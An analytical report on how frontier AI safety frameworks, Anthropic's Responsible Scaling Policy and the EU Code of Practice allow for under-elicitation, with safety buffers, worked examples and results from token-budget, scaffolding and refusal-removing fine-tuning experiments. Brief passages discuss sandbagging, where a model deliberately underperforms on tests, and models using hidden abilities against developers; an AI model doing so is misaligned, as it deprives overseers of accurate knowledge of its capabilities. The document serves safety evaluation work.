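# Safety buffers for under-elicitation in frontier safety frameworks and the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

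## Under-elicitation and the ways a safety rule can allow for it

A frontier safety framework is a written policy that ties levels of dangerous capability in an AI model to the safeguards its developer must have in place. The first appeared in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. Twelve had published theirs by the time METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, released *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These promises were voluntary, but legislators have begun to make them legal duties. Anterola, Ball and colleagues name the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), and METR adds New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

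Most frameworks rest on capability thresholds. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the frontier developers' industry body, defines these as capabilities at which a model may pose unacceptable risk to society without mitigation. A typical one is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. Developers could instead have set thresholds on training computation or on the estimated probability of harm. They use capability as a compromise because computation is a poor guide to danger and nobody can yet estimate the harm reliably.

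*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the link between threshold and safeguard as an "if-then" relationship. If a model reaches the threshold, its protection must reach a matching standard. This protection consists of security to prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and controls on use, such as filters and monitoring. A developer that cannot meet the standard should pause.

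All of this depends on whether the "if" condition is met, which the developer determines by testing. A test shows what the testers managed to get out of the model. Elicitation is the work of getting it out, through better prompts, tools, extra training or more computing time. Under-elicitation is testing that draws out less than the model can be made to show. The capability that matters for safety is achievable capability, which is what a relevant actor could get from the model with a stated level of resources and by a stated date. The elicitation gap is the difference between achievable capability and the measured result.

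### Why a low score is weak evidence

Completing a task shows that a model is capable of it, but failure may reflect either a lack of ability or poor elicitation by the testers. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on capability but not an upper bound, because no principled method exists for telling whether elicitation has reached its limit. In one of their examples, a model's success rate at exploiting a class of software flaws rose from 5% to 71% when other researchers changed the software around it.

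High scores can also be misleading, because the model may have memorised the answers or the test tasks may not represent real-world tasks well. Testers can look for memorisation by reading what the model did and comparing it with known solutions, but they can't find an untried technique in the record of a failed run.

Barnett and Thiergart leave room for a weaker and more useful claim about misuse. Testers only need to find the capabilities that attackers could find, so a low score is informative if the testers are better at elicitation than the attackers. Testers can have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training and the freedom to train it further on dangerous tasks. These advantages disappear if someone steals or publishes the weights, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testers could match a state with large resources.

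METR (2024) takes a somewhat more relaxed view in an example protocol for testing autonomous models. It argues that if a team at a developer cannot get much more out of a model in a month, that is "moderately good evidence" that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. The team may still have missed a simple trick, and progress elsewhere may later make the gains easy. In both views, the value of a low score depends on who is trying to do better and how hard they try. Neither view helps much with a model that acts against its developer on its own initiative, because such a model might use abilities that no human tester had found, and there is no human attacker to compare the testers with.

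### Four sources of error

A score can miss achievable capability for four reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Testers may use weaker techniques than someone misusing the model would, such as poor prompts, few tools, or crude scaffolding (software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and work in many steps). METR judges elicitation by whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the model's performance on the test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an April 2025 report on industry practice, ties the required effort to what the relevant adversaries could realistically achieve with their resources. By that standard, testing for misuse by a well-funded group may require more effort than testing for misuse by an amateur.

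Techniques also keep improving after the test. A post-training enhancement is a technique that improves a finished model without training a new one. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorts these techniques into five types: new tools such as a web browser, better prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among many candidate answers, and better data for fine-tuning (a short extra round of training). Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the original training, so people who cannot afford to train a frontier model can still improve one.

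To judge how far models have advanced since the last test, some frameworks use effective compute, a measure of capability growth that counts both training computation and better algorithms. If a developer doubles the computation and also finds an algorithm that needs half as much for the same result, effective compute quadruples. The measure works less well for a finished model than for a new training run, because better scaffolding can improve a model without changing its training. Davidson and colleagues address this by estimating how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement.

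The model's own behaviour can also lower its score. Developers train their released models to refuse harmful requests, and a refusal scores zero however much the model knows. In its guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024) classes refusals as "spurious" failures, which a little fine-tuning would probably remove. Testers can avoid most of this problem by using a helpful-only model, a version not trained to refuse. Sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability when tested, is harder to deal with. Fine-tuning on correct answers may reveal the ability, but only where people have those answers. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody has them for attacks that no human has discovered.

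Finally, samples are small. A suite may contain few tasks, and a model may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. METR saw large variation between repeated runs with identical prompts, even when the setting that controls randomness in the model's output was zero.

Sampling error can push a score up or down, while weak elicitation techniques, later gains, refusals and sandbagging all leave it too low. More runs reduce sampling error but don't correct these other problems, so a thousand runs with bad scaffolding would give a precise score that is still too low.

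### What a rule can do about it

The most obvious way to allow for under-elicitation is to require better elicitation. METR found that seven of the twelve published frameworks commit to this, and the EU Code of Practice calls for "state-of-the-art" elicitation. Under METR's guidelines, testers first work on a set of practice tasks and read the failed runs to find out why each one failed. They fix spurious failures, such as refusals and software bugs, or count those runs as successes. If the model seems to lack a skill, they try to teach it that skill on the practice tasks, and then leave any failures of this kind in the final test uncorrected. METR designed the protocol so that a small team could complete it in about a month with a few million dollars.

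Good elicitation deals with weak techniques, refusals and some sandbagging, but it cannot include techniques that nobody has invented yet. METR acknowledges that testers can also score a model too low by overlooking a weakness that was easy to fix, or too high by treating a real inability as a spurious failure.

A safety margin, which many documents call a buffer, is the distance a rule requires between the measured result and the threshold. Davidson and colleagues proposed one for post-training enhancements, with safeguards that start at capability levels below those currently thought hazardous. A margin can compensate for any of the four errors, because the arithmetic is the same whatever made the score too low. The right size is hard to choose. METR wants evaluators to declare that they believe their margin is sufficient, and wants someone to check that belief later against what the model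 turned out to do.

A margin also needs a scale on which distances are meaningful. This is one reason METR prefers a continuous, evenly spaced score to a single yes-or-no indicator. Setting a margin is harder when thresholds are described in words, and Anterola and colleagues complain that companies often apply such thresholds through internal tests that outsiders cannot check. Barnett and Thiergart object more fundamentally that a buffer gives warning only if milder capabilities appear well before dangerous ones. The gap between them may be smaller than expected, or both may arrive together, for instance when a new elicitation method improves all capabilities at once.

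A rule can also require a forecast of later capability gains and a date for retesting. This allows for improvements made after the test, which careful testing alone can't do. The Frontier Model Forum suggests treating results as valid for a limited period and scheduling the next assessment according to how fast techniques are likely to advance. It also warns that projections of capability are "indicative only". Since the forecast may be wrong, the retest date limits how long an error can last. But retesting helps only while the developer can still act on the new result. Once the weights are public, the developer can't recall them, so the forecast has to cover any fine-tuning outsiders may do for as long as people use the model.

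The last device is a rule-out standard, which treats a threshold as crossed unless the developer can show that the model remains below it, so an inconclusive test does not count as a pass. METR's protocol has a statistical version. If a safety argument needs 95% confidence that the model is below the threshold, and the 95% confidence interval includes the threshold, testers must either rerun the tasks until the interval excludes it or treat the model as above it. The standard does not reveal under-elicitation, however, so testers who under-elicit without knowing it will still report in good faith that they have ruled the capability out. The standard also produces false alarms, and for an early-warning threshold METR's answer is often to pause and build better tests before adopting safeguards against a risk that might not exist.

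### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how the devices interact. A developer sets its threshold at 60% on a suite of tasks, and its model scores 42%. Following the order in METR's protocol, the developer first raises the score to account for what the test could have missed, then compares it with the threshold. It adds 8 points for better elicitation by a misuse actor, 7 for gains before the next test and 5 for sampling error.

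| | First test | After better elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 42% | 49% |
| Allowance for a misuse actor's better elicitation | 8 | 1 |
| Allowance for gains before the next test | 7 | 7 |
| Allowance for sampling error | 5 | 5 |
| Total allowance | 20 | 13 |
| Adjusted score | 62% | 62% |
| Distance from measured score to threshold | 18 | 11 |

The model is 18 points below the threshold and the allowance is 20, so it fails, and the developer must apply the safeguards. Suppose the testers then remove the refusals, build better scaffolding and raise the score to 49%. They have found 7 of the 8 points that the developer had allowed for a misuse actor, which leaves 1 and cuts the total allowance from 20 points to 13. The adjusted score is still 62%, so the model still fails, but less of that result now rests on estimates, which are much easier to dispute than a measured score.

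The verdict held because the 8-point guess was right. If the testers had tried everything a misuse actor would try and reached only 44%, the guess would have been too large. The adjusted score would have been 44 plus 7 plus 5, or 56%, and the model would have passed. If they had reached 55%, the guess would have been too small, and the adjusted score would have been at least 67%. So a developer that thinks its margin is too wide has a good reason to test more thoroughly.

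More runs would be another way to pass. Sampling error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of runs, so cutting it from 5 points to just under 3 takes about three times as many runs. If the average stayed at 42%, the adjusted score would then fall just below 60%. This is legitimate if the testers count every run. METR asks for a statistical correction for early stopping, because a tester who keeps going until the interval looks good may have got that result by luck. More runs also won't help if the uncertainty comes from having too few tasks.

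The allowances for a misuse actor and for later gains add together. The developer's testers may learn the new techniques too, but the decision rests on a score of 42% until they test again. The 8 points are the gap between the testers and the misuse actor on the day of the test. The 7 points are what the misuse actor can gain from new techniques between that day and the next test. An actor who could reach 50% on the test day can therefore reach 57% by the end of the period, 15 points above the recorded score. METR (2024), in its experiments on post-training enhancements, likewise gives both the developer's own later improvements and the efforts of outside actors as reasons for a margin.

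The sum is too large if the developer counts one improvement twice. Suppose the misuse actor's 8-point lead comes from private scaffolding, and 3 of the 7 forecast points allow for similar scaffolding becoming public. The actor already has those 3 points, so the two allowances should total 12 instead of 15. Adding 5 for sampling error brings the total to 17, and the model passes by one point.

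## Experiments that measure how much capability an evaluation can miss

The worked example used invented allowances, but a real developer needs evidence to support the ones it sets. Since 2023, researchers have measured how much better a finished model performs when people put more effort into using it.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues made an early attempt to measure this in 2023 by reviewing published results on post-training enhancements. A 10% gain on a maths test may mean more or less than a 10% gain on a knowledge test, so they expressed each improvement as the extra training computation that would produce the same improvement, and called this the compute-equivalent gain.

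Suppose a model trained with compute C scores 40% on a test, and an enhancement raises its score to 55%. If a model without the enhancement would need training compute C′ to score 55%, the enhancement's compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means the enhancement raised the score on that test as much as training with five times the compute would have.

Davidson and colleagues used existing results rather than running their own experiments. They looked for a small model with an enhancement that beat a larger model without it, then divided the larger model's training compute by the smaller model's. This often gave only a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, maths and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to more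 than a 20-fold increase in training compute. Toolformer hardly improved on translation, although it had a translation tool.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates; about 1 on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark; about 2 on some others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
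| Prompting the model to reason step by step | About 9 on several benchmarks | None | About 10 times higher |
| LATS, a scaffold that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times higher |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language benchmarks | 0.3% | Unchanged |

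Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. Anthropic once used a buffer of six times effective compute, which would have covered a gain of 5 but not a gain of 20.

These numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate, and found smaller gains when they repeated the step-by-step calculation on newer models. Published techniques are also mostly the ones that worked. When scaffolding lets a model do something the bare model cannot do at all, the gain can't be sensibly compared to any amount of extra training computation, and these may be the cases that matter most.

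### Larger token budgets

More recent experiments measure the gap directly, as a change in score on one test. Much of this work varies the token budget, the maximum number of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) that a model may read and write in one attempt. Testers set this limit to save money, and until recently it rarely mattered because models got stuck long before reaching it.

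In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Working with the security company Irregular, AISI ran older and newer models on private hacking tasks, allowing up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did. A run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so an amateur could afford many runs.

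AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. At an 80% success rate, one recent model's horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. At the frontier, the estimate rose from about 2 hours to 14. AISI has put the longest task in the suite at 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation.

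The likely reason is that long tasks need more tokens. Across 78 of AISI's cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, the fewest tokens any model needed to finish a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. A low token cap therefore cuts off the hardest tasks first. One of AISI's tests, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

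It is less clear where the gains from more tokens stop. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and reports no plateau on "The Last Ones" or on a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) covers a later set of five models and reports that two levelled off on "The Last Ones". These were the oldest, Sonnet 4.5, which seems to have been too weak to use more tokens, and the newest, Mythos Preview, which had already completed most of the steps.

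McFadyen and colleagues, who mostly work at AISI, also tested whether the pattern holds outside cybersecurity. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five other benchmarks, with the same scaffold and five attempts per task in each condition. Models could submit up to 999 answers, and in half the runs they learned whether each answer was right. The table gives the average gain when the budget rose from the top of its usual range to the new cap.

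| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | New cap (tokens) | Increase in budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4 times | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 1.9 times | 0.3 |
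| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times | 0.3 |

The two low scores at the bottom have different explanations. Performance on HealthBench hardly changed with a budget 625 times larger, so extra tokens seem to be of little use for this kind of task. On SWE-Bench Pro, the usual budget was already large, and the new cap less than doubled it. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on how large the original test's budget was.

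The larger gains are also uncertain. The stated uncertainty for Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath is plus or minus 10 or 11 points, almost as large as the gains themselves, and the FrontierMath runs used only 12 problems.

Even within cybersecurity, the effect of extra spending depends on the task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, with a benchmark in which models investigate attacks as a defender would. Scores on Cybench rose with spending, but scores on the defensive benchmark did not improve meaningfully. Claude Opus 4.8 got the best defensive score at a lower cost than some of the other models.

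### Scaffolding

There is less evidence on scaffolding, and the results are harder to reconcile. In 2024, METR tested agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on a set of fairly easy tasks. OpenAI's post-training had raised the agents' performance by 26 percentage points, about as much as the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR then tried to improve the agents further with new prompts and tools, but the gains were smaller and not statistically significant. This suggests that outsiders may struggle to add much once a developer has fine-tuned a model well.

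That is hard to reconcile with the scaffolding gain from 5% to 71% that Barnett and Thiergart cite. The starting points may explain the difference, because a good scaffold adds much more when the first one was poor or lacked something the task needed than when it was decent. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues also note that scaffolding has become much more complex since METR's work, with agents that call other models and criticise their own work.

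Scaffolding also accounts for part of the gains from larger token budgets. AISI's agents could use 50 million tokens only because their scaffold summarised earlier work whenever the model's context window filled up. AISI says it cannot separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. It is therefore risky to allow 5 points for scaffolding and 10 for tokens as if they were independent, because the size of each effect depends on the other.

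### Fine-tuning for harmful tasks

OpenAI has made the most thorough public attempt to simulate someone misusing a model. Before it released the weights of gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumes an adversary with technical expertise, a computing budget in the millions of dollars and the ability to collect specialist data, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

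The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and answer specialist questions, including some about laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors.

The effect was largest on a set of written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the expert baseline of about 20%. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding browsing. A tester who used a helpful-only model with a browser would have found much of this gap without giving the model any specialist training. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols.

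The same approach achieved little in cybersecurity. After Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 hacking challenges, its score on harder, professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error. It solved nothing in simulated networks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Other methods, such as imitating successful runs and choosing among several possible next steps, added no more than four points.

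Fine-tuning can do more for a weaker model. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) reports that fine-tuning raised the score of Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, on one set of hacking challenges from 2.0% to 7.7% with one attempt per challenge, and from 3.0% to 9.6% with two. Wallace and colleagues suggest that gpt-oss gained so little because it had already had extensive training as an agent, and because most of its remaining failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too early.

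According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either field. High is a threshold in OpenAI's framework that calls for stronger safeguards. The advisers' conclusion seems reasonable given the scores, though OpenAI was judging a model it wanted to release. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have missed the model's maximum capability, because their training data was limited and their scaffolds were simple. Someone else could also train the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

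Removing refusals is easier than uncovering an ability that a model hides. Fine-tuning can recover abilities that researchers have trained a model to conceal, but it may not work on a model that sandbags without having been deliberately trained to.

### How fast a margin is used up

A margin also has to cover the progress models make before the next test. The best-known measure of that progress is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The tasks are mostly software tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

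At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.2 in six months (2^(6/3.6)). Suppose a developer sets a threshold at a horizon of 60 hours and its current model reaches 20 hours. That model is a factor of 3 below the threshold, and a successor that kept to the trend would cross it in just under six months.

The result is sensitive to the doubling time. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 (METR, 2026). AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks, at 2.5 million tokens and an 80% success rate.

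| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber tasks | 4.7 months | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |
| METR, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| METR, January 2026 | 89 days | 2.0 times | 4.1 times | 17 times |

All of these figures compare successive models. Testing one model again after six months could show a much smaller gain, because the gain would come only from better techniques for using the model, not from new training as well. The factor of 3.2 is therefore relevant to a developer that wants its margin to hold until it tests the next model. Estimating how much capability outsiders will elicit from the current model requires evidence like AISI's on token budgets.

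One model's cyber time horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours, a sixfold gain, with no change to its weights. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, new models would take about a year to make the same gain. AISI also found that, for models released over the past year, the frontier trend is about 60% steeper when they are tested with 50 million tokens rather than 2.5 million. A developer that tests with a small token budget may therefore underestimate both its current model's capability and how quickly its next model is approaching the threshold.

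The trend in time horizons is better established than any one model's position on it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task, and the doubling times changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in task lengths could reduce frontier models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

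A margin depends on where one model stands, so an error in that model's estimated horizon matters more than the stability of the trend. If the true horizon is 2.3 times the estimate, a threefold margin is mostly used up on the day of the test. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the rest would last about six weeks.

### Whether any fixed margin fits

It is hard to derive a single margin from these results. A margin of 5 percentage points would be far more than the gain from larger token budgets on HealthBench, but less than half the average gain on Humanity's Last Exam. It would cover the gain from fine-tuning gpt-oss for cyber tasks, but miss most of the biology gain unless the testers had already removed the refusals. A fixed factor has the same problem, since Davidson and colleagues found gains ranging from a factor of 1 to more than 20 for Toolformer alone.

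A margin based on old models may also be too small for new ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that later generations usually do better at large budgets, because they solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably. A developer that reused the gap measured on last year's model would probably underestimate the gap for its new one.

Diminishing returns put some limit on how much capability a misuse actor can gain by spending more. Where each doubling of the budget adds the same number of points, each further point costs more than the last, and the actor will eventually run out of money. AISI and Irregular also found that the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, falls at first as the budget grows. It later rises because the extra tokens go to runs in which the model has already made a mistake it can't recover from. But at $10 a run, the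 actor's money may last a long time, and AISI expects large budgets to become more accessible as token prices fall.

A more promising approach is to measure the margin separately for each test. McFadyen and colleagues calculate how steeply the score is still rising when the model reaches its token limit. They divide the points gained over the last doubling of the token budget by 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2, to get the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. They classify a gain of less than 1 point per tenfold increase as weak growth.

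A hypothetical model scores 44% with 5 million tokens and 48% with 10 million, against a threshold of 60%. The slope is 4 ÷ 0.301, or about 13 points per tenfold increase in tokens. If the trend continues, an actor who can use 100 million tokens would reach about 61%, so the 12-point gap below the threshold would be too small. If the model had scored 47.8% with 5 million tokens, the slope would be less than 1 point and the same gap would be ample, at least as far as tokens are concerned.

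This is still an extrapolation, and a curve can flatten or steepen outside the tested range. AISI is working on ways to predict results at large token budgets from runs at small ones. In the meantime, reporting scores at several token budgets would make it easier to check whether a developer had minimised under-elicitation, as the EU Code of Practice requires. The method tests only the effect of the token budget, so refusals, tools and fine-tuning need separate tests.

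One objection is that gains on benchmarks may overstate gains in real misuse. There is decent evidence that benchmarks overstate what models can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, and METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons projected from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the projections are 33 and 41 times longer.

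The experiments on elicitation have a similar weakness. McFadyen and colleagues count an attempt as successful if any of its submissions is correct, even when the model had no way to know which one was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking set. Someone searching public code for flaws could try that many times, but an intruder who must stay hidden on a live network probably could not.

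These are good reasons to doubt that a high score means real danger, but weaker reasons for a narrow margin. If a benchmark makes every model look more dangerous than it is, the developer should raise the threshold, but the gap between the measured and achievable scores stays the same. The objection supports a narrower margin only if the extra points a model gains from a larger budget are worth less in practice than the points it scores at a normal budget.

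A large allowance for extra tokens is probably easier to justify in cybersecurity than in biology. AISI finds that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. An attacker with a copy of the target software gets this feedback in seconds, while someone trying to grow a pathogen may wait days for a result and then not know what went wrong.

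## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: a fixed buffer, then forecasts, then risk reports

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, initially used a numerical safety margin but later dropped it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in September 2023, and many other developers modelled their frameworks on it. Anthropic has rewritten the policy twice, in October 2024 and February 2026, each time changing how it allows for under-elicitation.

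The policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Anthropic's 2023 models were at ASL-2. ASL-3 adds stronger controls on misuse and enough security that criminals and other non-state attackers are unlikely to steal the model's weights. Under the first two versions of the policy, testers mainly had to find out whether a model still belonged at ASL-2.

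### Version 1.0: a sixfold buffer

Anthropic (2023) designed its tests to trigger at capability levels slightly below those it was worried about, and aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute. It promised to repeat the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It would also test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

The buffer was mainly meant to keep a training run from passing the capability threshold before the next test. Suppose a dangerous capability appears at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the tests trigger at 100 units. A model tested at 99 units does not trigger them, and its effective compute can grow fourfold, to 396 units, before the next test is due. The threshold is then only about 1.5 times the model's effective compute (600 ÷ 396).

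That factor of 1.5 had to cover everything else, including training that continued while the testers worked, errors in the tests, and techniques that outsiders had and Anthropic lacked. By the end of the interval, the buffer could cover only a technique worth 1.5 times the training compute, and most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed were worth far more. Anthropic's testers already used some of these techniques, so an outsider would probably have added less than a technique's full value.

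Fourfold growth was the worst case. An appendix to the second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) gives a rough estimate of average yearly growth between 2018 and 2024. Training compute for frontier models grew 4.2 times a year, better algorithms were worth another 2.8 times, and post-training enhancements were worth about 3 times. Multiplied together, that is about 35 times a year.

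| Growth since a test just below the trigger | Increase in effective compute | What remains of a sixfold buffer |
|---|---|---|
| The most that version 1.0 allowed | 4 times | 1.5 times |
| Three months at the average pace | 2.4 times | 2.5 times |
| Six months at the average pace | 5.9 times | Almost nothing |

At the average pace, the three-monthly test would have come first, when a factor of 2.5 of the buffer remained. Version 2.0 lengthened the interval to six months and dropped the buffer. If Anthropic had kept it, average progress would have used it up just as the next test came due.

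Version 1.0 also had a number for elicitation. It classed a model as ASL-3 if the model could do something dangerous either immediately or after post-training work costing less than 1% of the total training cost. Anthropic later described this as "using 1% of compute for elicitation", but in version 1.0 the 1% was part of the definition of a dangerous model, not an amount testers had to spend. Testers had a vaguer duty to use techniques close to the best Anthropic had.

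The definition did settle how to treat refusals. Anthropic decided that training a model to refuse should not affect its level, because someone who steals the weights can almost certainly remove refusals for less than 1% of the training cost. Testers had to make a proper effort to avoid low scores caused by refusals.

For tests of autonomy, Anthropic also set a budget of about $1,000 per attempt, roughly the price of eight hours of an expert's time. This was generous, since AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average in 2026. Anthropic would raise the budget further to allow for known improvements it had not yet implemented. Someone also had to read the failed runs to look for spurious failures.

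The scoring of these tests also contained a margin. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks. If all the tasks were equally hard, a model that succeeded on 7% of its attempts would pass about half the tasks (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). Anthropic reasoned that a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved easily. It presented the 50% threshold as a way to implement the buffer, but gave no calculation linking 50% to a factor of six.

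Version 1.0 also had a plan for under-elicitation discovered after release. If a deployed model was later found to trigger the tests, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Anthropic expected that the buffer would usually make withdrawing the model unnecessary. Version 2.0 has no clause for this situation, although its routine tests cover existing models.

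### Why Anthropic dropped the number

To set a buffer in effective compute, testers have to estimate what a model at the threshold would score, without having seen one, and then work back by a factor of six in effective compute.

Suppose they expect such a model to score 80%, and expect scores to rise 10 points with each doubling of effective compute. A factor of six is about 2.6 doublings, so they set the trigger 26 points lower, at 54%. If scores near the threshold actually rise 20 points per doubling, those 26 points cover only 1.3 doublings, or a factor of about 2.4. This is smaller than the fourfold interval between tests, so a model could go from below the trigger to above the threshold without a test in between.

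Anthropic ran into this difficulty within a year. In an October 2024 review of how well it had followed version 1.0, kept on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) reported that its testers had not designed the tests in one domain to establish a sixfold buffer. They had relied on observation and rough predictions because their techniques could not give confident predictions. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but accepted that it might need quantitative predictions later.

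The same review found that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. That may be right, but Davidson and colleagues estimated that step-by-step prompting alone gave some earlier models a larger gain than the whole buffer allowed for. One round of tests was also three days late because the teams had used the time to improve their elicitation.

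Version 2.0 removed both the sixfold buffer and the 1% figure. Anthropic explained in the changelog that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to confidently predict "the precise buffer" it should require, and that specific methods can become outdated as research advances. Anthropic also dropped the three-month testing interval because it had led teams to prioritize the frequency of tests over their quality.

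This is a good argument against trusting the number six but a weaker one against having any minimum, because uncertainty about how far a model is from danger would normally call for a wider margin. Anthropic responded by requiring itself to argue that each model was far enough below the threshold, and to treat the threshold as crossed if it couldn't.

### Versions 2.0 to 2.2: forecasts and a rule-out standard

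Under version 2.0, Anthropic first runs a preliminary assessment to see whether a model needs full testing. It does if its results on automated tests in risky fields have improved by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in effective compute since the last fully tested model, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods have accumulated. Anthropic counted the elicitation improvements in months because it had no metric for them.

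Under the full test in Section 3.2 of the policy, Anthropic must meet four criteria to show that the model is unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements".

Anthropic must first develop threat models that identify the most likely and most serious ways the model could contribute to a catastrophe, including who would be involved and which missing abilities hold them back. It must then run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and check that a low score is not due to a fault in the test.

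The elicitation criterion replaced the 1% figure with a comparison to attackers. Under it, researchers must be unable to get sufficiently useful results from the model, even with enough resources "to extrapolate to realistic attackers". They assume that someone may steal the weights or get round the safeguards, so they test a version without safety training. At a minimum, they fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. They also consider what an attacker could gain from scaffolding, more fine-tuning and expert prompting.

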